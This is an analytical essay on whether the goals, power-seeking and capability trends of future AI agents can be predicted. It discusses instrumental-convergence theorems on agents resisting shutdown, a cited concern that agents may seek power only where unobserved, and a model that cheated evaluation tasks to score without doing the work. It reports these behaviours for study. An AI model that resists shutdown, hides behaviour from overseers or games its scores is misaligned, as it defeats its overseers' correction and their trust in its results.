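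An obvious reply to the paradox is that safety requires predicting only results. We can know that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, will play to win without knowing its next move. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that nobody has to predict every action, but they doubt that anyone can know an advanced system's goal well enough to predict the result. If "goal" just summarises how the system behaves, they say, using the goal to predict the behaviour is circular. If the system learned its goal in training, its makers may be wrong about what it learned. They imagine a robot trained to find a red square in a labyrinth. When it later gets hold of red paint, it paints the ground red, because that was what it had learned to value. They accept that engineers could solve the problem by building a known goal directly into a system, but they see no prospect of this for the systems most likely to reach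 general intelligence.

Their charge of circularity is weak. An Elo rating also summarises past behaviour, and using it to forecast the next game is ordinary induction. The robot example is a better objection. The robot would find the square in every training run under either possible goal, so even 1,000 successes would not change the odds between the two goals. The reply therefore works well for Deep Blue, whose programmers wrote the rules for winning into it, and less well for an agent that learned its goal in training and now faces unfamiliar conditions.

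Impossibility results from computer science don't settle the matter either. In 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues argued that no single algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program is safe. Their argument relies on the proof that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the same reasoning shows no algorithm can identify every program that behaves like a calculator, yet engineers build reliable calculators. They succeed because they can choose designs that are easy to check.

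It isn't clear how far that strategy extends to more capable agents. Soares and Fallenstein say that existing methods could verify that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement, but that verifying an AI general commanding a whole war would be a different problem. An AI system that designed a more intelligent successor would likewise have to judge the successor without working out all its actions. It might reason that the successor is sound because both of them reason in the same way. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent and sufficiently powerful formal system cannot prove its own consistency, so a system that relied on formal proof could not prove that their shared reasoning is sound.

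That leaves predictions that are probable but not certain. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would accept them only with provable error margins, which they say nobody can currently provide for systems likely to become generally intelligent. The Elo forecast of 0.99 also lacks a proof, but a chess player can play again after a loss, while humanity could not recover from extinction. Yampolskiy concludes that completely safe AI will never be possible, but that people can make AI safer because they can predict some things about the systems they design.

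### When the result itself exceeds our concepts

People may be able to describe an agent's results even when its methods are beyond them. Deep Blue's programmers, for example, could say what result they expected because they could define checkmate. Yampolskiy quotes a definition of "strong cognitive uncontainability", in which an agent can win with options that people couldn't have invented and wouldn't understand even if they glimpsed them in advance. A tenth-century engineer who saw the plans for a radio would have no reason to expect it to carry a voice, but he would recognise the voice when he heard it.

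Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, considers a harder case, in which people also lack the concepts to describe what an AI system could do for them. To illustrate it, he imagines humans aligned with ants, meaning that they do what the ants would want in terms of the ants' own concepts. He writes seven short memoirs, each narrated by a human who is aligned in a different way.

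Four of the memoirs are about disease. In one, the humans build bridges and spear anteaters but never study infection, so they don't know what to do when ants start dying. In another, they study infection in their free time and identify a deadly fungus, but continue with their usual tasks. In a third, the humans may only give the ants information, and they cannot explain infection to them. In the fourth, the humans may intervene, but only in ways the ants can recognise, so they lead infected ants away from the colony and never develop an antifungal. In every case the ants could notice in their own terms that the colony is dying, but the remedy is beyond their concepts. A rule that limits the humans to actions the ants understand also prevents them from using it.

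In a different memoir, the humans enjoy killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters to kill, raising them on vast farms and releasing them next to ant colonies. The ants cannot conceive of an anteater farm, but a count of ants eaten would still show the harm.

The sixth memoir is a harder test for predictions about results. The humans may not alter the sacred ant hill, but they may do anything else to protect it. They fill Mars with laboratories, use other planets to defend the ants, and guard against new diseases, meteorites and volcanic eruptions. An ant that predicted "the colony will be safe" might well be right, but its prediction would leave out almost everything the humans did. The ants might have liked to settle on other planets in slightly modified hills, but the rule against altering the hill prevents this.

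In the last memoir, a council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans do. It decides that the ants would probably like to travel close to the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the council's question is meaningful, because ants that could comprehend such possibilities would have to be different from what they are. Even a correct prediction would not help the ants here, because they could not judge the predicted result.

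Conitzer lists several weaknesses in the analogy. Ants could never have brought humans into this position, and humans and ants both evolved, whereas people create AI. He also sets aside whether each kind of alignment is feasible, assumes that human brains will stay roughly as they are, and accepts that he may have missed a better kind. He considers most of these problems unimportant because he only wants to picture what each kind of alignment would be like.

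A larger uncertainty is whether AI will ever be as far above people as people are above ants. Perhaps people can use language, culture and some help from AI to learn anything important that an AI system understands. Conitzer finds this more plausible than the idea that human intelligence is already close to a ceiling, but sees no grounds for confidence in it. He points out that physicists still lack a good intuitive understanding of quantum physics after a century. But physicists who can't picture what happens inside an experiment can still calculate how often a detector will click, whereas the ants have no equivalent way to describe the work on Mars.

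Conitzer thinks it is more realistic to expect AI that is vastly superior to people in some respects, such as speed or engineering, while its general understanding of the world remains inferior in some ways. One of his examples is a system that suddenly deploys an organism that kills everyone. People might be unable to foresee how the organism would work, but they already have the concepts to describe that result.

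## What can be said of whole classes of agents

The agent that may appear in the twelfth year of the grid operator's contract will belong to some classes that the operator can describe now, even though it can't describe the agent itself. If the agent runs in a data centre 3,000 km from the network, for example, it can't respond to a fault in less than 20 milliseconds, because a signal takes 10 milliseconds each way even at the speed of light. This limit holds for every agent at that distance, so an engineer can rely on it without knowing the agent's design or goal.

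Claims about most members of a class need more care. If 99 per cent of circuit breakers of one make work, a breaker picked at random from the shelf will probably work, but one from the box of customer returns may not. Similarly, a claim about most possible agents supports a prediction about an actual agent only if that agent resembles a random pick. Much of the disagreement about future AI agents is over whether they would resemble random picks.

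### Different goals, same means

Continued access to the switches is one of several means that would serve almost any goal. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that, whatever advanced agents want, people should expect them to try to survive, preserve their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) divided the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning one an agent pursues for its own sake. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some means are useful for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Later writers also counted power among these means.

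Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned the idea into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. To see how the theorems work, suppose an agent can let an engineer shut it down, which leads to one end state, or keep running and then choose among three others, each a different permanent arrangement of the network. Every end state has a reward, a number for how well it satisfies the agent's goal. The agent chooses the end state with the highest reward, but nobody else knows the rewards.

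1. Assume that the four rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, so that ties have zero probability.
2. Each end state then has the same chance, 1/4, of having the highest reward.
3. Shutdown is the best choice only if its own reward is the highest, which has probability 1/4.
4. Keeping running is therefore the best choice with probability 3/4.

With 99 arrangements to choose from instead of three, the figure would be 99 per cent. The shape of the distribution doesn't matter as long as it is the same for every reward.

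Turner and colleagues don't need to assume a distribution. They take any assignment of rewards to states and consider every way of rearranging it. If there are four states, one of which is shutdown, four different rewards can be arranged in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them. They say a claim of this kind holds for "most" reward functions if, whatever the starting rewards, it is true for at least as many rearrangements as the reverse claim. They warn in a footnote that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice.

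They define an agent's power in a state *s* as its average ability to achieve goals from there:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(*s*) − R(*s*)].

V*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, R(*s*) is the reward for already being there, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for every step the agent must wait for it, and the fraction in front keeps the total finite. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can move freely between two states and stay in either has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

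Turner and colleagues prove that states with more options give an agent more power under most reward functions, and that under certain symmetries in the environment an agent usually does best by keeping its options open. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player caught by the ghosts stays on one final screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of lasting patterns of play. Staying alive is therefore better under most reward functions, even though most of them do not resemble the game's score.

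But more power isn't always better. In one of the same paper's examples, one route gives the agent a power of 3/4 and another gives it 2/3, yet the less powerful route is best with probability 2/3. The more powerful route leads to an extra end state but takes longer to reach the other two, so it is best only if the extra state is the best of the three. Turner and colleagues caution that their theorems describe optimal behaviour in finite environments, whereas trained systems are rarely optimal and rarely see everything relevant, and that the results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

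### The dispute over "most agents"

The figure of 3/4 depends on treating shutdown like any other end state. Suppose developers train the agent to accept shutdown, so that its reward for shutdown is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, while the other three rewards still lie between 0 and 1. Half the time, the reward for shutdown is above 1 and is therefore the highest. The other half of the time, it falls in the same range as the others and is the highest one time in four. Shutdown is then best with probability 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/4) = 5/8, and the chance that continuing to run is best falls from 3/4 to 3/8.

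Counting end states can also mislead. If the agent regarded the three network arrangements as equally good, they would count as one draw against one other, and the probability would be 1/2. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. Thorstad argues that either developers can make agents safe by offering them Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would see that its states are all much alike, and so counting states was never a good guide to what the agent would do.

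A defender can reply that the real alternatives to shutdown differ considerably. An agent that keeps running can decide whether a hospital or a factory has power, and that choice would matter for many goals. The reply is fair, but it assumes something about what goals are likely to be about, and the argument was supposed to work without such assumptions.

Thorstad's other main objection is that rearranging rewards tells us little about an agent whose rewards someone has shaped. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more rearrangements that would make him a criminal. But his upbringing didn't select his values at random from these rearrangements, so he wasn't lucky to avoid the criminal ones. Turner and colleagues accept that designers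 try to specify good rewards, but add that rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and rejects the orthogonality thesis itself. It calls stories about an AI system that turns the Earth into paperclips highly unrealistic, because they assume that an agent's intelligence and values are absolutely separate. If the two are linked, a random draw is the wrong model for a very intelligent agent's goals. But the orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so someone could accept it and still expect training to produce some goals far more often than others.

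J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* assumes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent's desires are a random draw. Gallow points out that an agent may not pursue something even if having it would help. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he won't try to become one, because he values the money less than the time it would take. In the small example, suppose that resisting shutdown reduces the agent's reward by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that all four rewards are spread evenly over that scale. The probability that resisting is best then drops from 75 to about 50 per cent. If resisting reduces the reward by 0.5, the probability is about 27 per cent.

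Gallow finds three biases in agents with random desires. They tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, that preserve their desires, and that give them more options later. A bias here means only that an agent facing *n* options picks one of them with probability above 1/*n*, which for ten options could be 11 per cent. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement. An agent whose only goal is to deliver milk quickly, for example, would be irrational to stop and develop advanced technology first. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the instrumental convergence thesis also needs an account of what it is for something to "promote" a goal.

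Even an agent that pursues power might not pursue much of it. Thorstad observes that most people seek money, but few rob banks and fewer try to rule the world, partly because they also care about other things. The argument for catastrophe works only if agents would seek power even if doing so permanently disempowered humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they care somewhat about the welfare of people elsewhere.

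### A partial defence

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, by the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), is the most careful reply to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's argument. It assumes an agent that maximises expected utility, which means the agent assigns a number to each outcome and picks the option with the highest average, weighting each outcome by its probability. Tarsney assumes only three things about the agent's goals. Any set of goals is as probable as the same set with the numbers swapped between outcomes, no range of goals is ruled out in advance, and the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

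On his account, an option gives an agent more power if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. A random agent is more likely to choose an option that leaves open everything another does and more. Survival is usually such an option, because a surviving agent can often do nothing and get the same result as if it had been destroyed. Getting free information usually is too, since the agent can always ignore it. If the wider option extends the range in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it.

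Real choices rarely look like this, because most options rule out something that another would allow. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one a random agent will probably prefer. In the four-outcome version of his example, the agent can either rule out one outcome and leave the other three equally likely, or raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, with the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0, while one that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the other three at 0.

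| Agent | Expected utility if it strikes one out | Expected utility if it boosts one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent wants the power to avoid the one bad outcome, and the second wants the power to secure the one good outcome. Someone who doesn't know which sort of agent is more common can't say which option most agents would take.

The gap matters less when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty. Almost every goal would favour pursuing such power, unless the agent already expects to do very well or would lose a great deal by trying. He thinks instrumental convergence may predict little in a world with many powerful parties, where pursuing power is risky. So the operator has more reason to worry about power-seeking if a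 single agent could gain control of every network than if dozens of rivals can each block the others.

Tarsney also notes that even a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough reason to worry. That reduces the force of Gallow's point about weak biases, but it doesn't show that the chance is that high. One agent's power also doesn't always reduce another's. In a group of friends so deferential that any of them could choose the pizza toppings for everyone, each has absolute power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way.

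### What trained systems have done

These calculations leave out which goals training tends to produce, but experiments can reveal them. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers rewarded for seeing fewer tomato plants in need of water. It put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but in places with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. Instrumental convergence predicts neither result. An agent that wanted keys only as a means would stop collecting them once it had enough to open the chests, but this one had come to treat them as an end.

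A later version of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites a more direct test from 2023, in which the language models that researchers had tuned to maximise their reward in games took the most power-seeking actions. This fits the idea that pressure to achieve a goal encourages the pursuit of power, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the games rewarded power and the models learned to collect the reward. Either way, the tendency varied with the training, so nobody can work out its strength by counting possible goals. The paper adds that punishing the behaviour may not remove it, because an agent might learn to seek power only where nobody is watching closely.

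As evidence on the other side, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that language models can interpret a crude instruction as a person would. But it is one conversation, and a model's description of what it would do is weak evidence of what it does when it can act.

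### Consistency and exploitation

Tarsney's results apply only to agents that maximise expected utility. Some researchers think that highly capable agents will do so, whatever their goals, because others could exploit them if they didn't.

Suppose the grid operator's agent would rather repair line A than line B, B than C, and C than A, and will pay £1 from its budget to exchange a job for one it prefers. It starts with C. A contractor offers it B for £1, then A for another £1, then C for a third. The agent now has the job it started with and £3 less, and the contractor can begin again. *Superintelligence isn’t Approximated by a Rational Agent*, an online essay that rejects the argument, sets it out in three steps:

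1. Agents that do not maximise utility according to coherent preferences are vulnerable to dominated strategies, which leave them worse off by their own standards than something else they could have done.
2. Superintelligent agents are unlikely to follow dominated strategies.
3. Superintelligent agents will therefore have coherent preferences, or something close to them.

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley challenged the first step. An agent might have no preference between two options, and still have none after one of them improves slightly. Suppose the agent can repair the hospital's line, repair that line and save £100, or repair the factory's line. It prefers the cheaper hospital repair to the more expensive one, but has no preference between the factory repair and either of them. It seems open to exploitation, since it could swap the cheaper hospital repair for the factory repair,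 and then swap that for the more expensive hospital repair. It can protect itself by never accepting an option that is worse than one it has already given up.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the coherence argument, replied by asking for an example of how such an agent behaves in a few situations, where the behaviour is incoherent yet not dominated. The repair case seems to provide one. An agent that starts with the factory job will swap it for the expensive hospital repair, but will refuse that swap if it has already given up the cheap hospital repair for the factory. No fixed set of utilities for the three jobs can produce this pattern. To swap the cheap repair for the factory, and the factory for the expensive repair, the agent would have to value each job it accepts at least as much as the one it gives up. It then couldn't prefer the cheap repair to the expensive one.

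A defender of the claim that capable agents maximise a utility function could say that an expensive repair counts as a different outcome after the agent has turned down a cheap one, so a utility function would still fit the agent's behaviour. But if every difference in history can create a new outcome, a utility function will fit almost any behaviour, and the claim would no longer help predict what capable agents do.

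The online essay gives a different counterexample, in which a scientist cannot rank searching for alien life against her other options, because the search might end in a Nobel Prize or an invasion, but she searches anyway. This is less convincing because a scientist with coherent preferences could act the same way if she valued searching highly. Readers of the essay also found its formal model hard to follow.

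The second step is also open to question. An agent loses money to a contractor only if some contractor notices the circle and can exploit it, and the agent's developers may then fix that one circle and leave others in place. Tarsney doubts that pressure to avoid sure losses would turn every well-optimised agent into an expected-utility maximiser, though he assumes it because doing so is standard. Coherence would not reveal an agent's goal in any case, since an agent that wants above all to shut down at noon can have consistent preferences.

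### Limits on every agent

Physical limits, such as the speed of light, don't depend on what an agent wants or how consistently it wants it. Limits on computation can be just as firm, but they usually apply to a method rather than a result. A network with 80 switches has 2⁸⁰ possible arrangements, and an agent that checked a trillion of them every second would need about 38,000 years to check them all. It might still find an excellent arrangement within a second if it could rule out most of the others without checking them.

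Chaos limits what any agent can predict, because small uncertainties in a chaotic system grow exponentially. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) explains that weather simulations are useful for several days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess from historical records for the same place. If errors double every day, they grow about a thousandfold in ten days, so instruments 1,000 times as precise would extend a useful forecast by only about ten days, and instruments a million times as precise by about twenty. No agent can extend its forecasts indefinitely, because quantum physics leaves some uncertainty at the scale of atoms, and chaos can amplify it until it affects large objects.

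The operator can therefore be confident that no agent will predict in March which lines a December storm will bring down. An agent may still be able to forecast how many storms a typical December brings, because the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable, though in some systems the statistics also change unpredictably. Heninger and Johnson think it likely that chaos in the brain makes some important aspects of human behaviour impossible to predict, which would make people harder to manipulate. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how much of the brain's activity is chaotic.

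However, a limit on prediction doesn't always limit control. An agent that can't predict a storm's path can recommend burying the cables so that the path matters much less. Similarly, someone trying to influence a person may not need to predict each reply if they can adjust to each one as it comes.

### Showing what is possible

Physics can also support claims about what some agent could do. In exploratory engineering, researchers work out a detailed and plausible way to build a future technology without predicting that anyone will build it. In 1903 the Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky argued that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one first reached space. In modern notation his equation is

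Δv = vₑ ln(m₀/m₁),

where Δv is the rocket's gain in speed, vₑ is the speed of its exhaust, and m₀ and m₁ are its mass before and after it burns its fuel. To gain 8 km/s, roughly the speed of a satellite in low orbit, a rocket with an exhaust speed of 4 km/s must start with about 7.4 times its final mass, ignoring gravity and air resistance. With an exhaust speed of 1 km/s the ratio is nearly 3,000. The first figure is in the range for liquid fuels, and the second is closer to gunpowder. Tsiolkovsky could therefore identify a promising fuel without knowing who would build the rocket, or when.

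*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, proposes adding explicit assumptions about AI to this method. Researchers would first define a technology precisely, such as a probe that can copy itself from materials in another star system. They would then assume, for example, a given number of AI workers with human-level skills and a given speed, and estimate the time or resources those workers would need. The only public example Epoch AI could think of is Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system in an economy with abundant robot labour. Binder found that such a system could double in size in a matter of weeks.

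This approach works even if no one can foresee a superintelligent agent's ideas. If a billion AI workers who match the best human experts could build something within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. But if the first billion would probably fail, the smarter ones might still find a way, so the method gives only a lower bound on what is possible. Physical limits give an upper bound. For example, a signal travelling at the speed of light takes 20 milliseconds to reach an agent 3,000 km away and return. If engineers can design a system that uses such an agent to isolate a damaged line within 50 milliseconds, the best possible time at that distance is between 20 and 50 milliseconds, whatever agents turn out to be like.

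A design on paper may still have a problem that nobody notices until someone builds it. Epoch AI's list of successes includes Arthur C. Clarke's proposal for communications satellites, made about 19 years early, but Epoch AI admits that it selected these successes and that a list of every failed attempt might look much worse.

### Facts from the armchair

In the eighteenth century David Hume argued that people learn what causes what from experience and never from reasoning alone. Critics of speculation about AI similarly ask how anyone could know what a superintelligent agent would do when nobody has observed one. Gallow ends his introduction with a version of this complaint, writing that the dangers of AI "are not easily identified from the armchair".

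The objection applies when someone uses these results to predict what an actual agent will do. It doesn't affect the 3/4 in the shutdown example or the proof that an agent with circular preferences can lose £3, because both are mathematical results. Predictions about actual agents depend on how attractive training makes shutdown compared with other end states, and on whether training removes exploitable preferences. The claims about light, storms and rocket fuel are better supported because they already rest on centuries of measurement. But someone still has to check whether a particular system is chaotic, which is uncertain for the brain.

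Not having observed agents is also no reason to be confident that they will be harmless. Thorstad and Gallow argue that the case for catastrophe lacks support, but they don't show that catastrophe won't happen. If the grid operator's board knows nothing about how its supplier trains agents, it has no more reason to believe the 3/8 than the 3/4. It could learn more if the supplier asked trained agents to shut down under many different conditions, varying how much shutting down would set back their goals, and counted how often they complied.

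## Extending trends to systems that do not yet exist

The grid operator would learn about existing agents from the supplier's shutdown trials. The contract also covers agents that nobody will train for another ten years, and the board can only reason about those by extending a pattern from past systems. For example, it might read that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete doubles every few months, and ask how long those tasks will be in the twelfth year.

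The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that past data alone can't answer such a question. He invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before some future time T, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. These emeralds support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two rules imply different colors for an emerald first examined after T. We can't dismiss "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would need a date to define "green". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) explains that people who learn by induction need some way to tell projectible predicates, which they can extend to new cases, from the others.

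Rules that agree now and diverge later are common in forecasting, and many are much less contrived than grue. Suppose task length grows exponentially forever under one rule and levels off at 1,000 hours under another. When the exponential curve reaches *x* hours, a standard S-shaped curve with that ceiling reaches 1,000*x*/(1,000 + *x*). At 40 hours on the exponential curve, the S-shaped curve is at 38.5, a difference no existing test could detect. At 4,000 hours on the exponential curve, the S-shaped curve is at 800.

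### Facts that license an extrapolation

Norton (2003) argues in *A Material Theory of Induction* that "All induction is local," meaning that facts about a subject license inferences about it. He compares two inferences with the same form: some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples do; and some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples do. The first is so safe that chemistry textbooks rely on it, but the second is fragile. Norton explains that bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally share their physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons, so no such fact licenses the second inference.

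He applies the same idea to curves. The simplest curve that fits, which people often say they choose, depends on the variables and the family of curves they start with. For a growing population, scientists would prefer an exponential curve to a fifth-degree polynomial that fitted equally well, because exponential functions appear in the laws of growth. The board should therefore ask what facts about AI would make its progress exponential.

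*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models and checked by people, suggests possible grounds for extrapolating AI trends. The supply of computing power follows from the economics of hardware, investors are putting large sums into AI, and researchers have found scaling laws, which are regular relations between the resources used to train a model and how well it performs. These facts support an extrapolation only while they hold. Investment can't keep multiplying once it is a large share of the economy. Some recent progress may also have come from moving money into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. If so, that part of the progress will slow when there is little money left to move.

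Norton's theory has a weakness here, because the board would need another induction to learn that investment will continue, and that induction would need its own licence. In a later book, *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton grants that there is "something like a regress" in his view. *The Facts of the Matter* (2022) objects that the main disputes about induction concern what standards and aims people ought to have, and that material facts don't settle them. Two forecasters could agree about every chip factory and budget and still disagree about how heavily to weigh the last two years. Asking for the facts is still useful, because a forecaster who names continued investment as the licence has told the board what to watch.

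### Three forecasts from one model

The best-known AI trend comes from METR (2026), a nonprofit in California that evaluates AI systems. Its measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert and fit a logistic curve to each agent's results. One way to write the curve is

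P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where P is the probability that the agent completes a task that takes a person time *t*, *k* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, since P is 1/2 when *t* equals *h*.

In January 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of 320 minutes. METR also fitted exponential trends from three starting years. A trend with a doubling time of *d* days implies a horizon of 320 × 2^(365/*d*) minutes a year after Opus 4.5.

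| Trend since | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17 times | 93 hours |

After two years, the slowest trend gives about 70 hours of human work and the fastest about 1,600 hours. After twelve years, the slowest gives about 14,000 years and the fastest about two trillion years, at 2,000 working hours per year. Neither twelve-year figure is a sound basis for planning a switching contract.

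The starting point is uncertain too. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, so the one-year forecasts range from 10 to 211 hours. Of the 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. The results also depend on which tasks are included. When METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because METR had changed the tasks. Ten-hour tasks are more like Norton's wax than his bismuth, because tasks that take people equally long can differ in whatever makes them hard for an AI system.

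In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical modelling, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. If the doubling times stayed the same, a 20 per cent cut would reduce the three one-year forecasts to about 15, 30 and 74 hours, a smaller effect than that of the choice of starting year. The corrected estimate for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, was 12 hours, but Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so there were too few failures to show where its limit lay.

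METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. Extending the three trends from Opus 4.5 to Astra's release in September gives about 14, 24 and 49 hours. A 40-hour working week falls between the last two, so the extrapolation was reasonably accurate over nine months. The comparison is loose, because METR had again changed its tasks and added much longer ones.

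### When the score stops measuring the work

A trend can continue smoothly even after the number it tracks no longer measures the same thing. In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that sometimes cheated by getting a task's score without doing the work the task was meant to require. Its 50 per cent horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating. The estimate is lower if cheating runs count as failures and higher if they count as successes. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to 13 months of progress on the fastest trend and almost two and a half years on the slowest. Measuring more precisely how long people take to do the tasks would not narrow this gap.

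The choice of success rate matters nearly as much. Before the March correction, METR's figures for Opus 4.6 were about 14.5 hours at a 50 per cent success rate and 63 minutes at 80 per cent. A grid operator would not give switching commands to an agent that fails half the time, or even one time in five.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. As METR itself noted, its original tasks differed from real work in that a computer could score the answers, no other agents were involved, resources were rarely limited and mistakes were rarely punished. Witkin also complains that the human completion times came from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. If the sample doubled the measured length of every task, it would double every horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged. A bias that grew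 with task length would distort the doubling time as well.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's chart with data on how AI companies use their own systems. He calculates that, at 80 per cent success, METR-style estimates are 33 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times the horizon in Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. If that continued, reducing METR's figures by a fixed percentage would not correct them. However, the companies chose what to release, and Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic.

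### Trends that people work to maintain

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. He predicted that the doubling would continue for a decade and bring the number to about 65,000. In 1975 he revised the rate to a doubling every two years. The trend became known as Moore's Law, although nothing in physics requires it.

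Chip makers need new lenses, chemicals and design software to be ready at the same time. From the 1990s the industry published shared roadmaps that listed what each generation of chips would require and when. A lens maker risked losing customers if it fell behind the schedule and might find no buyers if it ran far ahead. Firms therefore planned for the forecast rate of progress, which helped make the forecast come true.

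When firms aim to meet a trend, its continuation reveals less about the technology. Further doublings might be easy, or they might be hard but achievable at rising cost. Firms aiming at the target might hit it 90 per cent of the time in the easy case and 80 per cent in the hard one. Five hits in a row would then raise even odds on "easy" to only (0.9/0.8)⁵, or about 1.8 to 1. If nobody were aiming, and the hit rate were still 90 per cent in the easy case but only 30 per cent in the hard one, five hits would raise the odds to 243 to 1. A long run on schedule is therefore good evidence that firms can meet the schedule while they keep paying for it, but weak evidence that the next doubling will be cheap.

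AI companies set public targets. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. An investor who believes the date may pay for the computers that help OpenAI meet it. Sarma and colleagues call this effect reflexivity. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. After several hacking incidents in 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down. If they slowed down because of a forecast of dangerous progress, the forecast would fail even if its reasoning had been sound.

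### How AI forecasts have turned out

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*, a study of 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it between 15 and 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions were much like everyone else's, and predictions that had already failed were similar to those that could still come true. The study is good evidence that people used to produce dates without a reliable method, but it doesn't show that all such dates are too early.

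Recent forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely an AI system was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on other questions, gave it 2.3 per cent on average, and AI experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute reported that benchmark results suggested the median expert in a newer panel was again substantially underestimating progress.

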